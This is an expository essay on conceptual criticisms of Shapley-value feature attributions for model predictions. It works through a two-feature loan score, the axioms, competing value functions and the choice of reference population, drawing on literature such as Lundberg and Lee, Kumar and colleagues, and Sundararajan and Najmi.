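# Conceptual criticisms of Shapley-value explanations of model predictions

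## How a Shapley explanation is computed

A Shapley-value explanation takes one prediction of a machine-learning model and divides it among the model's inputs. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 30, while the average applicant scores 10. The explanation might attribute 12.5 of the extra 20 points to the applicant's steady job and 7.5 to her savings. The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain by acting together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, and it spread through machine learning after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a framework that came with free software.

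People want such explanations because the most accurate models are often too complicated for anyone to read. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, also point to legal pressure, such as the notices that American lenders must give applicants they turn down. If a model's score is just a weighted sum of its inputs, explaining it is easy, because each input's share is its weight times its value (measured from some agreed zero point). But suppose a model gives 10 points for a steady job and another 20 for having both a steady job and savings. The model doesn't determine how much of the 20 belongs to the job and how much to the savings, so the Shapley value uses a rule to divide them.

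### From games to models

The rule is easiest to see when the players are people. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, considered traders who each own one glove, where a matching pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove sells for nothing. Suppose two traders have right gloves and one has a left. They enter a room in random order, and each is paid the amount her arrival adds to what the people in the room can earn. The left-glove trader adds a dollar unless she enters first, so she averages 2/3 of a dollar over the six possible orders. Each right-glove trader adds a dollar only if she enters second, right after the left-glove trader. This happens in one order out of six, so she averages 1/6 of a dollar. The three payments add up to the dollar that the group earns.

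A game consists of n players and a function v that assigns a worth v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when she joins it. Her Shapley value is her marginal contribution to the coalition of players who joined before her, averaged over all orders in which the players can join.

To explain a prediction, the analyst starts with a model f and one input x, such as the record of one applicant. The model's input features are the players. The analyst must still define the value function v, because a game needs a number for every subset of players and a model accepts only complete records. As Chen and colleagues put it, models are not coalitional games by default. For each subset S, the features in S keep the applicant's own values, and the analyst chooses a convention for handling the absent ones. The value v(S)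 is then the model's output under that convention.

With v in place the rest is arithmetic. Write N for the set of all n features, π for an order of them, and P for the set of features that come before feature i in that order. The attribution of feature i, the number that the explanation assigns to it, is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P\cup\{i\})-v(P)\right].$$

Many orders put the same features in front of i, and one can collect them. If S is the coalition in front, its members can stand in |S|! different arrangements and the features behind i in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements. This gives the subset form, which most papers print:

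$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

Each weight is the fraction of feature orders in which exactly the members of a given coalition come before the feature being explained. With three features, a given feature comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. When it comes second, each of the other two comes before it equally often. Its contribution therefore gets weight 1/3 when it joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when it joins either single feature, and 1/3 when it joins the pair.

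### A loan score with two features

The loan model in full is

$$f = 10\,x_1 + 20\,x_1x_2,$$

where x1 is 1 for an applicant with a steady job and 0 otherwise, and x2 is the same for savings. Among the bank's applicants each feature is 1 half the time, and the two are independent. The applicant in question has both, so her score is 30.

For absent features, let the convention be to average the model's output over the values that applicants have. With no feature present, v is the average score over the four equally common kinds of applicant, who score 0, 0, 10 and 30, so v(none) = 10. With only the job present, her score is 10 or 30 depending on savings, so v(1) = 20. With only the savings present it is 0 or 30, so v(2) = 15. And v(both) = 30. Two features can join in two orders:

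| Order of joining | The job adds | The savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then savings | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Savings, then job | 30 − 15 = 15 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The attributions are 12.5 and 7.5, and they sum to 30 − 10 = 20.

The Shapley method averages over the orders in which features can be added because a quicker method, removing one feature at a time from the complete record and noting the drop, can give shares that don't add up to the total being explained. Here the quicker method gives 30 − 15 = 15 points for the job and 30 − 20 = 10 for the savings, a total of 25 when there are only 20 to explain. The shares can also add up to too little. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the result certain to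 be 1, so the quicker method gives both values a share of zero. But hiding both lowers the chance of a 1 to 3/4, which leaves 1/4 unexplained. Under the Shapley rule, whichever value joins first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average share of 1/8.

### Four axioms

Averaging over orders is one way to arrive at the Shapley value. The other is to write down properties that a division ought to have and to show that only one division has them all. Štrumbelj and Kononenko listed the four that are now standard:

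- Efficiency (also "completeness"): the attributions sum to v(all) − v(none).
- Symmetry: if two features make the same contribution to every coalition that contains neither, they get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: the attributions for the sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each.

Efficiency follows at once from the orders. Within any single order the contributions run from v(none) up to v(all) without gaps, so they add up to the difference, and so does their average. (Game theorists usually set v(none) to zero. A model's average output is rarely zero, which is why the subtraction appears.)

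The loan example shows why the axioms leave only one answer. The score is the sum of two terms, and each can be treated as a game. The first term, 10·x1, averages 5 over all applicants and equals 10 for this one, so it has 5 points to divide. Savings don't affect this term, so they get 0 by the dummy axiom and the job gets all 5 by efficiency. The second term, 20·x1·x2, also averages 5 but equals 20 for this applicant, which leaves 15 points. Job and savings play identical roles in it, so by symmetry each gets 7.5. By additivity, the totals are again 12.5 for the job and 7.5 for savings, this time without considering the order in which features join. The general proof likewise breaks any game into pieces simple enough for the other three axioms to determine how each is divided, then uses additivity to combine the results. Critics have questioned whether an explanation should have to satisfy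 additivity.

Accounts differ on the number of axioms because some list the dummy axiom separately, while Shapley's original paper, *A value for n-person games*, included it in the efficiency axiom and so had three. Sobolev lists these three in *Shapley value*, an article in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*. Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a different set of axioms. One of theirs is "consistency", which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of which other features are present.

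As given here, these axioms are all statements about v. The dummy axiom, for instance, concerns a feature that never changes v, which need not be the same as a feature that the model f ignores. The uniqueness result holds for one v at a time, so the formula will return another unique answer if it is given another value function for the same model and applicant.

### Three value functions

Three conventions for absent features dominate the literature.

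- The baseline value function replaces the values of absent features with those of a single reference input, the baseline, such as an applicant with neither job nor savings.
- The marginal value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones and averages the model's output over the draws; many papers call it "interventional".
- The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the applicant on the present features, and averages in the same way; its other name is "observational".

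In symbols, with b for the baseline, X for a random record from the data, and a bar for the features outside S, the three are

$$f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}),\qquad E\left[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\right],\qquad E\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

The loan calculation used the marginal value function. The conditional value function gives the same four numbers because job and savings are independent among the bank's applicants.

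### How the method reached machine learning

Shapley's *A value for n-person games* starts from the idea that players should be able to evaluate every prospect before them, including having to play a game, and it provides a number for that prospect. It was not meant to explain model predictions. Statisticians later used the formula to divide up, among the predictors in a linear regression, its R², which is the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace this use to Kruskal in 1987 and to Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001. In that game, v(S) is the R² of a regression with only the predictors in S, so computing it for every subset means fitting a separate regression each time.

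Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the method to single predictions. In work from 2009, they and a colleague also retrained the model for each subset of features. In their 2010 paper, they instead kept one trained classifier and averaged its output over the possible values of the absent features, counting all values as equally likely. The loan example works the same way, except that they subtracted v(none) from every value, which would make the example's four values 0, 10, 5 and 20. They also estimated the attributions from a random sample of orders, since the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature.

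In 2016 Lundberg and Lee presented the first version of their work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, as an extension of this method. The SHAP paper, published a year later, showed that six existing explanation methods, several with no apparent connection to game theory, all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, and that within this class only the Shapley values meet the paper's conditions. It defined SHAP by the conditional value function but suggested treating the features as independent to make the computation manageable, which in practice yields the marginal value function. The marginal value function is now dominant, and the most common software packages use it, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026).

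### One prediction or a whole dataset

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set aside the regression work because it solves a different problem. Dividing R² among features ranks them by their importance across all the training data, whereas dividing a prediction concerns one applicant. People easily confuse the two, partly because analysts often build such rankings from single explanations by computing attributions for many inputs and averaging their absolute values or squares, as Whitehouse and colleagues describe.

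The loan model is small enough to do this by hand. The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant gives:

| Applicant | Score | Attribution of job | Attribution of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 30 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Job, no savings | 10 | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| Savings, no job | 0 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −7.5 | −2.5 |

Each row sums to the score minus 10. The average absolute attribution is 10 for the job and 5 for savings, so a ranking over the dataset would put the job well ahead. But for the applicant with a job and no savings, the two attributions are equally large and cancel out. The criticisms in the following sections concern explanations of single predictions, which are the rows of this table. The dataset ranking matters only where those explanations' faults carry over to it.

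### Where the criticism enters

Critics object to almost every step of this procedure. An applicant who asks why her score was 30 receives an average over orders of joining, and some critics say it isn't clear which of her questions that answers. Others object to the treatment of absent features, because v(none), v(1) and v(2) all depend on a convention that the model doesn't supply. The loan example also assumes that the features are independent. People with steady jobs tend to have savings, and when features are correlated, the marginal and conditional value functions give different attributions for the same score. Another objection is that the attributions hide interactions. The model gives 20 points for the combination of job and savings, but a reader can't tell from the attributions of 12.5 and 7.5 that the combination matters. The amount of computation is also a problem, because two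 features need only four values of v but thirty need more than a billion. Finally, critics question what someone can conclude from the attributions about the model, or about what the score would be if the applicant lost her job.

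## What question the attribution answers

The applicant with a job and savings asks why the model gave her a score of 30, and she receives the numbers 12.5 and 7.5. Critics complain that it isn't clear what question these numbers answer. They may mean that her question is ill-posed and has no definite answer until it is made more specific, or that the numbers are a definite answer to a question she didn't ask. Critics often conflate these complaints, but completing the question resolves the first, while the second calls for a different kind of explanation.

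### Why this score rather than which other?

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, but they often leave the alternative unsaid. Kumar and colleagues take this point from Miller's 2019 survey of the social science of explanation, in which Miller credits the philosopher Peter Lipton. They apply it to Shapley explanations, where the alternative is usually the model's average output, so the applicant's question becomes "Why 30 rather than 10?"

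Their objection is that people ask for explanations when an outcome surprises them, and they may not have expected the average. There may not even be a possible case with the average score. In the loan example there is one, because applicants with a job and no savings score exactly 10. But if the bonus for having both a job and savings were 24 points instead of 20, the four kinds of applicant would score 0, 0, 10 and 34, for an average of 11, which no applicant can score.

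On its own this is a weak objection. People can sensibly ask why a family has more children than the average of 1.9, even though no family has 1.9 children. The original example, where a matching applicant does exist, is more troubling. She has a job and no savings, so she differs from our applicant only in savings, and savings must account for the whole 20-point gap between them. Yet the explanation attributes 12.5 of those points to the job, so it can't be comparing our applicant with the one who scores 10.

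Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, worked out what the comparison is. They showed that an attribution computed against a whole distribution of reference cases equals the average of the attributions computed against each case separately. (This holds for the marginal value function but not for the conditional one.) For the loan applicant there are four equally common reference cases:

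| Reference applicant has | Reference score | Points to divide | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Savings only | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Job only | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

"Why 30 rather than 10?" is therefore shorthand for four comparisons, each with an applicant who could exist. This largely answers the objection that the average describes nobody. But the job's share ranges from zero to all 30 points across these comparisons, and the average hides that variation.

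Merrick and Taly conclude that the person asking should choose the reference cases deliberately. Their procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain", is to state a contrastive question that picks out the reference cases, estimate the attributions against a sample of them, and summarise the results with their uncertainty. To explain why a grading program gave an essay a B+ rather than an A−, for instance, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with every essay submitted.

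They tried this on a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. The model had given a borrower with a high income a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applications, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, the recent accounts received 0.11 and the other three features 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The main reason stays the same, so changing the comparison group brings only a modest gain here. But a rejected borrower presumably wants to know how she differs from the people who got loans, and from the first set of numbers she would have concluded that her credit score had nothing to do with her rejection.

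Merrick and Taly warn that the average attribution can mislead even when the reference cases are chosen deliberately. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, for a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day received an average attribution of only 3, against 47 for temperature. But the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with individual reference cases, and its average was small because its positive and negative values nearly cancelled. They recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on their mean, or grouping reference cases that give similar attributions and reporting each group separately.

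Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, goes further and lets the asker's beliefs and preferences determine the comparison. If someone wants to know why her credit score is average instead of good, comparing her with the average is useless, because there is almost no difference to divide among the features. Watson also imagines two patients with identical medical records and the same poor prognosis for diabetes, one of whom would rather cut down on fat and the other on carbohydrates. When the comparison group is chosen to suit each patient, body mass index gets an attribution of about 95 for the first and 43 for the second, while blood pressure gets 29 and 67.

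Because the attributions change while the record and the model stay the same, a critic could conclude that they are arbitrary. Watson holds that no single explanation is right for everyone, though some suit a given asker better than others. That seems right, but the asker then has to know what she wants and translate it into a set of reference cases. Watson's algorithm, by design, doesn't specify how to come up with the candidates.

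### The average over orders

Even with a single reference case, the Shapley value averages over the orders in which features change. In the first row of the table, the reference applicant has neither a job nor savings. If she gets the job first, her score rises by 10. If she gets savings first, her score stays the same, and the job then adds 30. The job's attribution is 20 points, the average of 10 and 30.

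Kumar and colleagues point out that each contribution to a coalition is the answer to a different contrastive question. One question is why the prediction is 10 rather than 0 for someone without savings, and another is why it is 30 rather than 0 for someone with savings. The average, 20, is not the answer to either. With ten features, there are 512 such questions about each feature. They doubt that an average over "all possible contrastive explanations" is a sensible summary, because people care about some contrasts much more than others.

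The defence is that the model doesn't specify an order, and picking one arbitrarily can divide credit unfairly. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the model multiplies three yes/no features together. All three are 1 in the case to be explained and almost always 0 elsewhere. If the features always join in the same order, the last one gets nearly all the credit, even though the three play identical roles. This fixed-order rule meets the conditions that Lundberg and Lee had claimed were enough to single out the Shapley value without a separate symmetry axiom, so their claim was wrong and the axiom is needed. The Shapley value satisfies it by averaging over every order.

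Averaging is meant to treat the features equally, which has little to do with what the asker wants to know. If she takes her savings as given and wants to know what her job added, compared with someone who has neither, the answer is 30 and she doesn't need an average. Kumar and colleagues are right that the average may not answer anyone's question, but that doesn't make it ill-defined.

### Long-winged beetles

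Kumar and colleagues support their argument with a case about beetles, which they quote from Miller's discussion of Lipton. Beetles of a certain species grow unusually long wings if they live at certain temperatures and carry at least one of two mutations. According to Lipton, the temperature explains why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't better than either mutation does, because long wings require the temperature but don't require either particular mutation. Kumar and colleagues call this view "fundamentally at odds" with splitting the outcome among all three factors.

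They don't specify a value function, but a simple one is enough. Let v(S) be 1 if S contains the temperature and at least one mutation, and 0 otherwise. For a beetle with all three, this is the glove game again, with the temperature as the left glove, so the shares are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation.

The Shapley value thus ranks the temperature far ahead of either mutation, as Lipton does, and to that extent the example supports the method. But Lipton would cite only the temperature, whereas the Shapley value gives the two mutations a third of the credit in total. Removing one factor at a time matches Lipton better, since removing the temperature takes away the full point and removing either mutation alone changes nothing.

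But the rankings no longer agree if the beetle carries only M1. Lipton still prefers the temperature, even when we know that M1 was the mutation responsible. The temperature and M1, however, get 1/2 each when the comparison is with a beetle that has none of the three factors. Removing one factor at a time doesn't restore the preference either, because this beetle needs both factors for long wings.

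Lipton prefers the temperature as an explanation because all the long-winged beetles share it, whereas only some of them have M1. It is reasonable to want an explanation to identify what long-winged beetles have in common, but dividing up one beetle's outcome won't do that. The example therefore counts against Shapley explanations for anyone who wants to know this, but much less for someone who wants to know how this beetle came to differ from a particular other one.

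### Does additivity deserve its place?

Critics also dispute the claim that the Shapley value is the only acceptable division. Its uniqueness depends on additivity, the axiom about sums of games. Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games doesn't mean much. They quote a 1994 textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy.

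Without additivity, other rules become possible. Kumar and colleagues offer one that gives dummy features zero and splits the total equally among the rest. (Their printed formula divides by the number of dummy features, evidently a slip.) This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom. For our applicant, it gives 10 points each to the job and savings.

The rival rule is a bad one, as its inventors show. For the model 10·x1 + 2·x2, with the same applicants as before, the average score is 6 and an applicant with both features scores 12, which leaves 6 points to divide. Each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average, which gives 10 × 1/2 = 5 and 2 × 1/2 = 1. The rival rule gives 3 and 3, even though one feature counts five times as much as the other. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for models of this kind.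 But they object that for models that aren't sums, the Shapley value can be just as uninformative, because it splits joint effects equally.

Sundararajan and Najmi give a reason to think that adding games is meaningful for a prediction. They say that an attribution forces a linear description onto a function, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, so one would expect its attributions to be the averages of the trees' attributions.

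The table of four reference applicants is another case, because averaging over reference cases also involves adding games. If we apply the rival rule to each row separately, the job and savings get 15 and 15 in the first row, 30 and 0 in the second, 0 and 20 in the third, and nothing in the fourth, so the averages are 11.25 for the job and 8.75 for savings. If we apply the rule after averaging the games, it gives 10 and 10. The two results should match, and Merrick and Taly use linearity, which is additivity together with scaling, to prove that they always do with the Shapley value. Additivity is a natural requirement if one wants to read an attribution as an average of comparisons.

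The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. In 1985 Young replaced that axiom with strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency. It requires that a feature's attribution not fall unless one of the feature's contributions falls. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry. The rival rule violates strong monotonicity. If the weight of x1 in the last example rises from 10 to 20, the rule raises the attribution of x2 from 3 to 5.5, although the contributions of x2 haven't changed.

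Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, concede that additivity's normative appeal is "arguably weaker" than that of the other axioms and replace it with two conditions against manipulation. The first is that a group of players can't gain by lowering its own worth. The second is that a group can't gain by shifting worth among its members while everyone else's contributions stay the same. When the players are features, an analyst might do the manipulating. Basteck and Huettner imagine a drug company that wants its treatments to look important in a model of patients' health. The company shouldn't be able to raise the treatments' combined attribution by re-engineering the features so that credit only moves from one treatment to another.

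Together with efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, these conditions yield the Shapley value for any number of players except two. But if we strengthen the second condition to cover manipulations that also change outsiders' contributions, the only efficient and symmetric rule left is to give every player the same amount. The argument therefore favours the Shapley value only once an analyst has specified which kinds of manipulation she is worried about.

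*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) requires additivity only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the original game, which are versions of it restricted to some of the players. In the loan example, the 20 points consist of 10 from the job alone, 5 from savings alone, and 5 that appear only when both are present. All three parts come from the same model and applicant, so there is no need to add her game to an unrelated one.

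Together, these results make it hard to dismiss the Shapley value as the product of one arbitrary axiom. They help less with the applicant's problem, because she may care no more about monotonicity or manipulation than she did about additivity.

### What does 7.2 mean?

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. They study importance across a whole population, with prediction error as the value function. In that setting they prefer LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the increase in prediction error when a feature is dropped, which is easy to understand. They also see no reason to expect importance to add up across features, particularly when features interact.

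For a single prediction, the attribution has a well-defined meaning. We pick another applicant at random and replace her values with our applicant's, one feature at a time and in random order. The attribution for savings is the change in the score when we replace the savings value, averaged over the random applicants and orders, which here is 7.5 points. An attribution twice as large means an average change twice as large. But few people who see "savings: 7.5" on a chart would guess this meaning, and "importance" is a poor word for it, as the hour of the day in the bicycle model shows.

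Removing one feature at a time gives numbers that are easier to read, since each is the drop in the expected score from hiding that feature. But, as in the loan example, these numbers may not add up to the total.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat summing to the total as part of the attribution problem, because someone who asks for an attribution wants the whole difference divided among the features. On this view, Verdinelli and Wasserman's doubts about additive importance are a reason to ask for something other than an attribution, but they don't show that the result is incorrect as an attribution.

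### A definite answer to a different question

The question an attribution answers is roughly "How should this difference be divided under these rules?" It has exactly one answer once the model, the record, the value function with its reference cases, and the axioms are fixed. Critics are right to call the question ill-posed when it is only "Why 30?" or when a chart of attributions doesn't state the comparison, but not when it is fully specified. Most of the arguments above are better understood as claims that people rarely want to ask the fully specified question.

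A small example shows how much the two can differ. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two yes/no features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second one is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. The average output over the four combinations is 0.75. When both features are 1, the output is 1. The first feature guarantees this output on its own, but the second does not.

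The attributions are 0 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. When the first feature joins first, it moves the expected output from 0.75 to 1. When it joins second, it moves the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel. The second feature adds 0.5 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second.

Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading. They do mislead a reader who wants to know which feature settled the prediction. The answer to what Létoffé and colleagues call a "Why?" question is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and here that set contains only the first feature. But 0 and 0.25 are the correct Shapley division of the 0.25 by which the output exceeds the average. Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function rather than the formula, so they propose to keep the Shapley value but replace the expected output with a value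 function that depends on which sets of features guarantee the prediction.

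## What it means for a feature to be absent

Létoffé and colleagues could replace the value function and keep the Shapley formula because the two are separate choices. The uniqueness theorem applies only once the value function is fixed. The loan model alone can't determine that function, because it has no output for a record with a blank savings field.

The analyst has to add what *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls a subset function, which takes a record and a list of present features and returns a number. This number mustn't depend on the values of the absent features, and with every feature present it should normally equal the model's own output. For our applicant, these conditions fix v(both) at 30 and leave the other three values free. By choosing those values, an analyst could produce any pair of attributions she liked. If she set v(none) = 10, v(job) =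 10 and v(savings) = 30, for example, the job would get nothing and savings would get 20, and this would be the unique Shapley division of that game.

Analysts derive the values from the model by some convention for removing features, but there are many conventions. Covert and colleagues found 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and they describe each by how it removes features, which model output it uses, and how it summarises the results. These three choices can be combined in any way, and the Shapley axioms bear only on how the results are summarised.

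### Axioms about the model and axioms about the game

Sundararajan and Najmi compare four methods presented as based on the Shapley value. Three use the conditional, baseline and marginal value functions. The fourth, Integrated Gradients, adds up each feature's effect on the output along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Their main criticism is that the theorem's guarantees apply only to the value function v, but people cite the axioms as guarantees about the model f. Under the conditional value function, a feature that the model never uses can still change v, so the dummy axiom doesn't guarantee it an attribution of zero.

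In one example, the model squares a feature y and ignores a feature x. Nearly all records have x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2 equally often, but one very rare kind of record has x = 5 and y = 5. The average output is about 2.5 and the output for the rare record is 25, so a difference of about 22.5 must be divided between the two features. If x is added first, x = 5 identifies the rare record, so the expected output v rises to 25 and adding y changes nothing. If y is added first, adding x changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature about 11.25, even though the model ignores x.

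Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional attributions break linearity, but this is the same problem, because additivity fails only when the analyst drops an unused feature from the list. Their example adds a second model that returns x. The attributions for the sum of the two models total 26.5, and x and y get 13.25 each. If the first model is explained alone, with y as its only feature, y gets 22.5, which doesn't match its share of the sum. If both features stay on the list for both models, each gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which adds up to 13.25. Dropping an unused feature would be harmless if unused features always got zero.

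To see whether this happens with real data, they trained a model on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The ten features were age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. They used lasso regression, which fits a weighted sum and sets the weights of less useful features to exactly zero. The model kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one of the serum measurements. The seven unused features still received non-zero attributions under the conditional value function, but received zero under the baseline value function.

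These attributions could mislead an auditor checking whether a model ignores a forbidden feature. They may still be suitable for other purposes, depending on whether an attribution should describe only the model or also the statistical dependence among features, which is the subject of the next section.

The behavior the paper demonstrates on sparse data is harder to defend. The simplest way to compute the conditional value function is to average the model's output over the records that match the applicant on the present features. Suppose her income, savings balance and rent each appear in no other record. Once any one feature is present, her record is the only match, so v equals her own score and the remaining features add nothing. Each of n features comes first in 1/n of the orders, so they all get equal shares, however the model uses them. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of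 random noise is enough to make every value unique and all ten attributions identical.

Counting near matches can reduce the sparsity problem. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting patients within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the patient being explained on each present feature. The two widths gave different attributions, with no obvious reason to prefer either. The sparsity result concerns this way of estimating the conditional value function from a finite dataset. Better estimators exist, but each makes its own assumptions about how to fill the gaps between records, so the analyst still has to make a choice that the axioms don't cover.

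### One baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi favour the baseline value function and call the result Baseline Shapley. It has its own uniqueness theorem, with axioms about f. For a given baseline, it is the only method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry as well as affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity (and some minor technical conditions). Affine scale invariance requires that attributions stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Demand monotonicity requires that if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature does not lower its attribution.

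The conditional value function violates demand monotonicity, which requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature increases, the feature's attribution doesn't fall either. Suppose the model is 100x + y and the data consist of three equally common records (x, y), which are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attribution to y is about 16 for the record (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1). Someone who compared the two would think that the model penalises y.

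The extra axioms are necessary because, once features can take any value on a scale, infinitely many methods satisfy the original four. If we replace demand monotonicity with proportionality, the unique method becomes Integrated Gradients instead of Baseline Shapley. For the model (x1 + x2)³, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the feature values. So even after the analyst has fixed the model, the input and the baseline, two different methods can each be defended as the only right one.

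For the loan applicant, the natural baseline is someone with neither a job nor savings. Against that reference applicant, as we saw, the job gets 20 and savings get 10, instead of 12.5 and 7.5. (Integrated Gradients also gives 20 and 10 here, although it gets there by way of applicants with half a job.)

The obvious objection is that the baseline is arbitrary. A common default is a row of zeros, and Chen and colleagues show that just recoding a feature can then change its attribution. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction for a man. His gender gets an attribution of zero if the dataset codes men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if it codes men as 1.

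The same thing can happen at the bank if its database records unemployment instead of employment, so that a 0 now means the applicant has a job. The all-zeros baseline is then someone with a job and no savings. This produces the values v(none) = 10, v(job) = 10 and v(savings) = 30 from the start of this section, so the job's share drops from 20 to 0 and savings' share rises from 10 to 20. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the analyst converts the baseline along with the feature, and a default baseline of zero stays at zero.

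Using the average of each feature as the baseline removes the dependence on coding. But the average of a yes/no feature is usually a value that no record contains, such as half male and half female. Our applicant's average baseline has half a job and half of "savings". With this baseline, the formula 10·x1 + 20·x1·x2 gives 12.5 to the job and 7.5 to savings, the same as averaging over applicants. But suppose the bank's programmers wrote the model as rules, with 30 points for a job and savings, 10 for a job alone and 0 otherwise. The rules and the formula give every real applicant the same score. Under the average baseline, however, the rules give 20 to the job and 10 to savings, because they count half a job or half of "savings" as none.

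Sundararajan and Najmi see being able to choose the baseline as an advantage. When a bank explains why it rejected an applicant, it can use a baseline applicant of the same age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things she can change. They admit that someone has to choose the baseline and understand how it affects the explanation, and that sometimes no baseline stands out. In that case they suggest averaging over many baselines, which amounts to using the marginal value function. Features the model doesn't use still get zero credit, because they get zero against each baseline.

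### The reference population

Averaging over many baselines still requires choosing whose records to average over. Suppose the applicant applies at another branch. Half the applicants there have jobs, as before, but only one in ten has savings, and having a job is again independent of having savings. The model and her record stay the same. The table shows the four values of v and the resulting attributions for this branch and for the earlier choices.

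| Absent features come from | v(none) | v(job) | v(savings) | v(both) | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at the first branch | 10 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Applicants at the second branch | 6 | 12 | 15 | 30 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Someone with neither | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Someone with a job only | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

At the second branch savings come out ahead of the job, because they distinguish her from nearly everyone else there.

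It can seem reasonable for an explanation to change with the comparison group. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a neural network on an American health survey to predict whether people would die within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with everyone in the survey, his age and sex mattered most. When he was compared only with older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, because being active is more unusual at that age. An epidemiologist would probably want the second explanation.

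They recommend forming reference groups automatically, by clustering people on features such as age and sex that they cannot change to reduce their risk. In their tests, attributions computed relative to older men identified the influential features better than attributions computed relative to the whole population. But the tests replaced features with older men's average values, so they were bound to favour attributions that used the same comparison group.

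Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, measured how much the convention matters by comparing seven ways of removing features from a model of house prices in King County. For one house, the floor area of 1,360 square feet lowered the predicted price by $97,000 under the marginal value function and by $316,000 under the conditional one. Across all the test houses, the marginal value function put more weight on the building's quality grade and the conditional one on floor area. They found similar variation in models of polymers and of HIV drugs.

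Some of this variation must come from approximation rather than from how the methods define absence. Two of the seven methods used the same marginal value function, one with the full training data and the other with a condensed summary of it, but they ranked grade and floor area in opposite orders.

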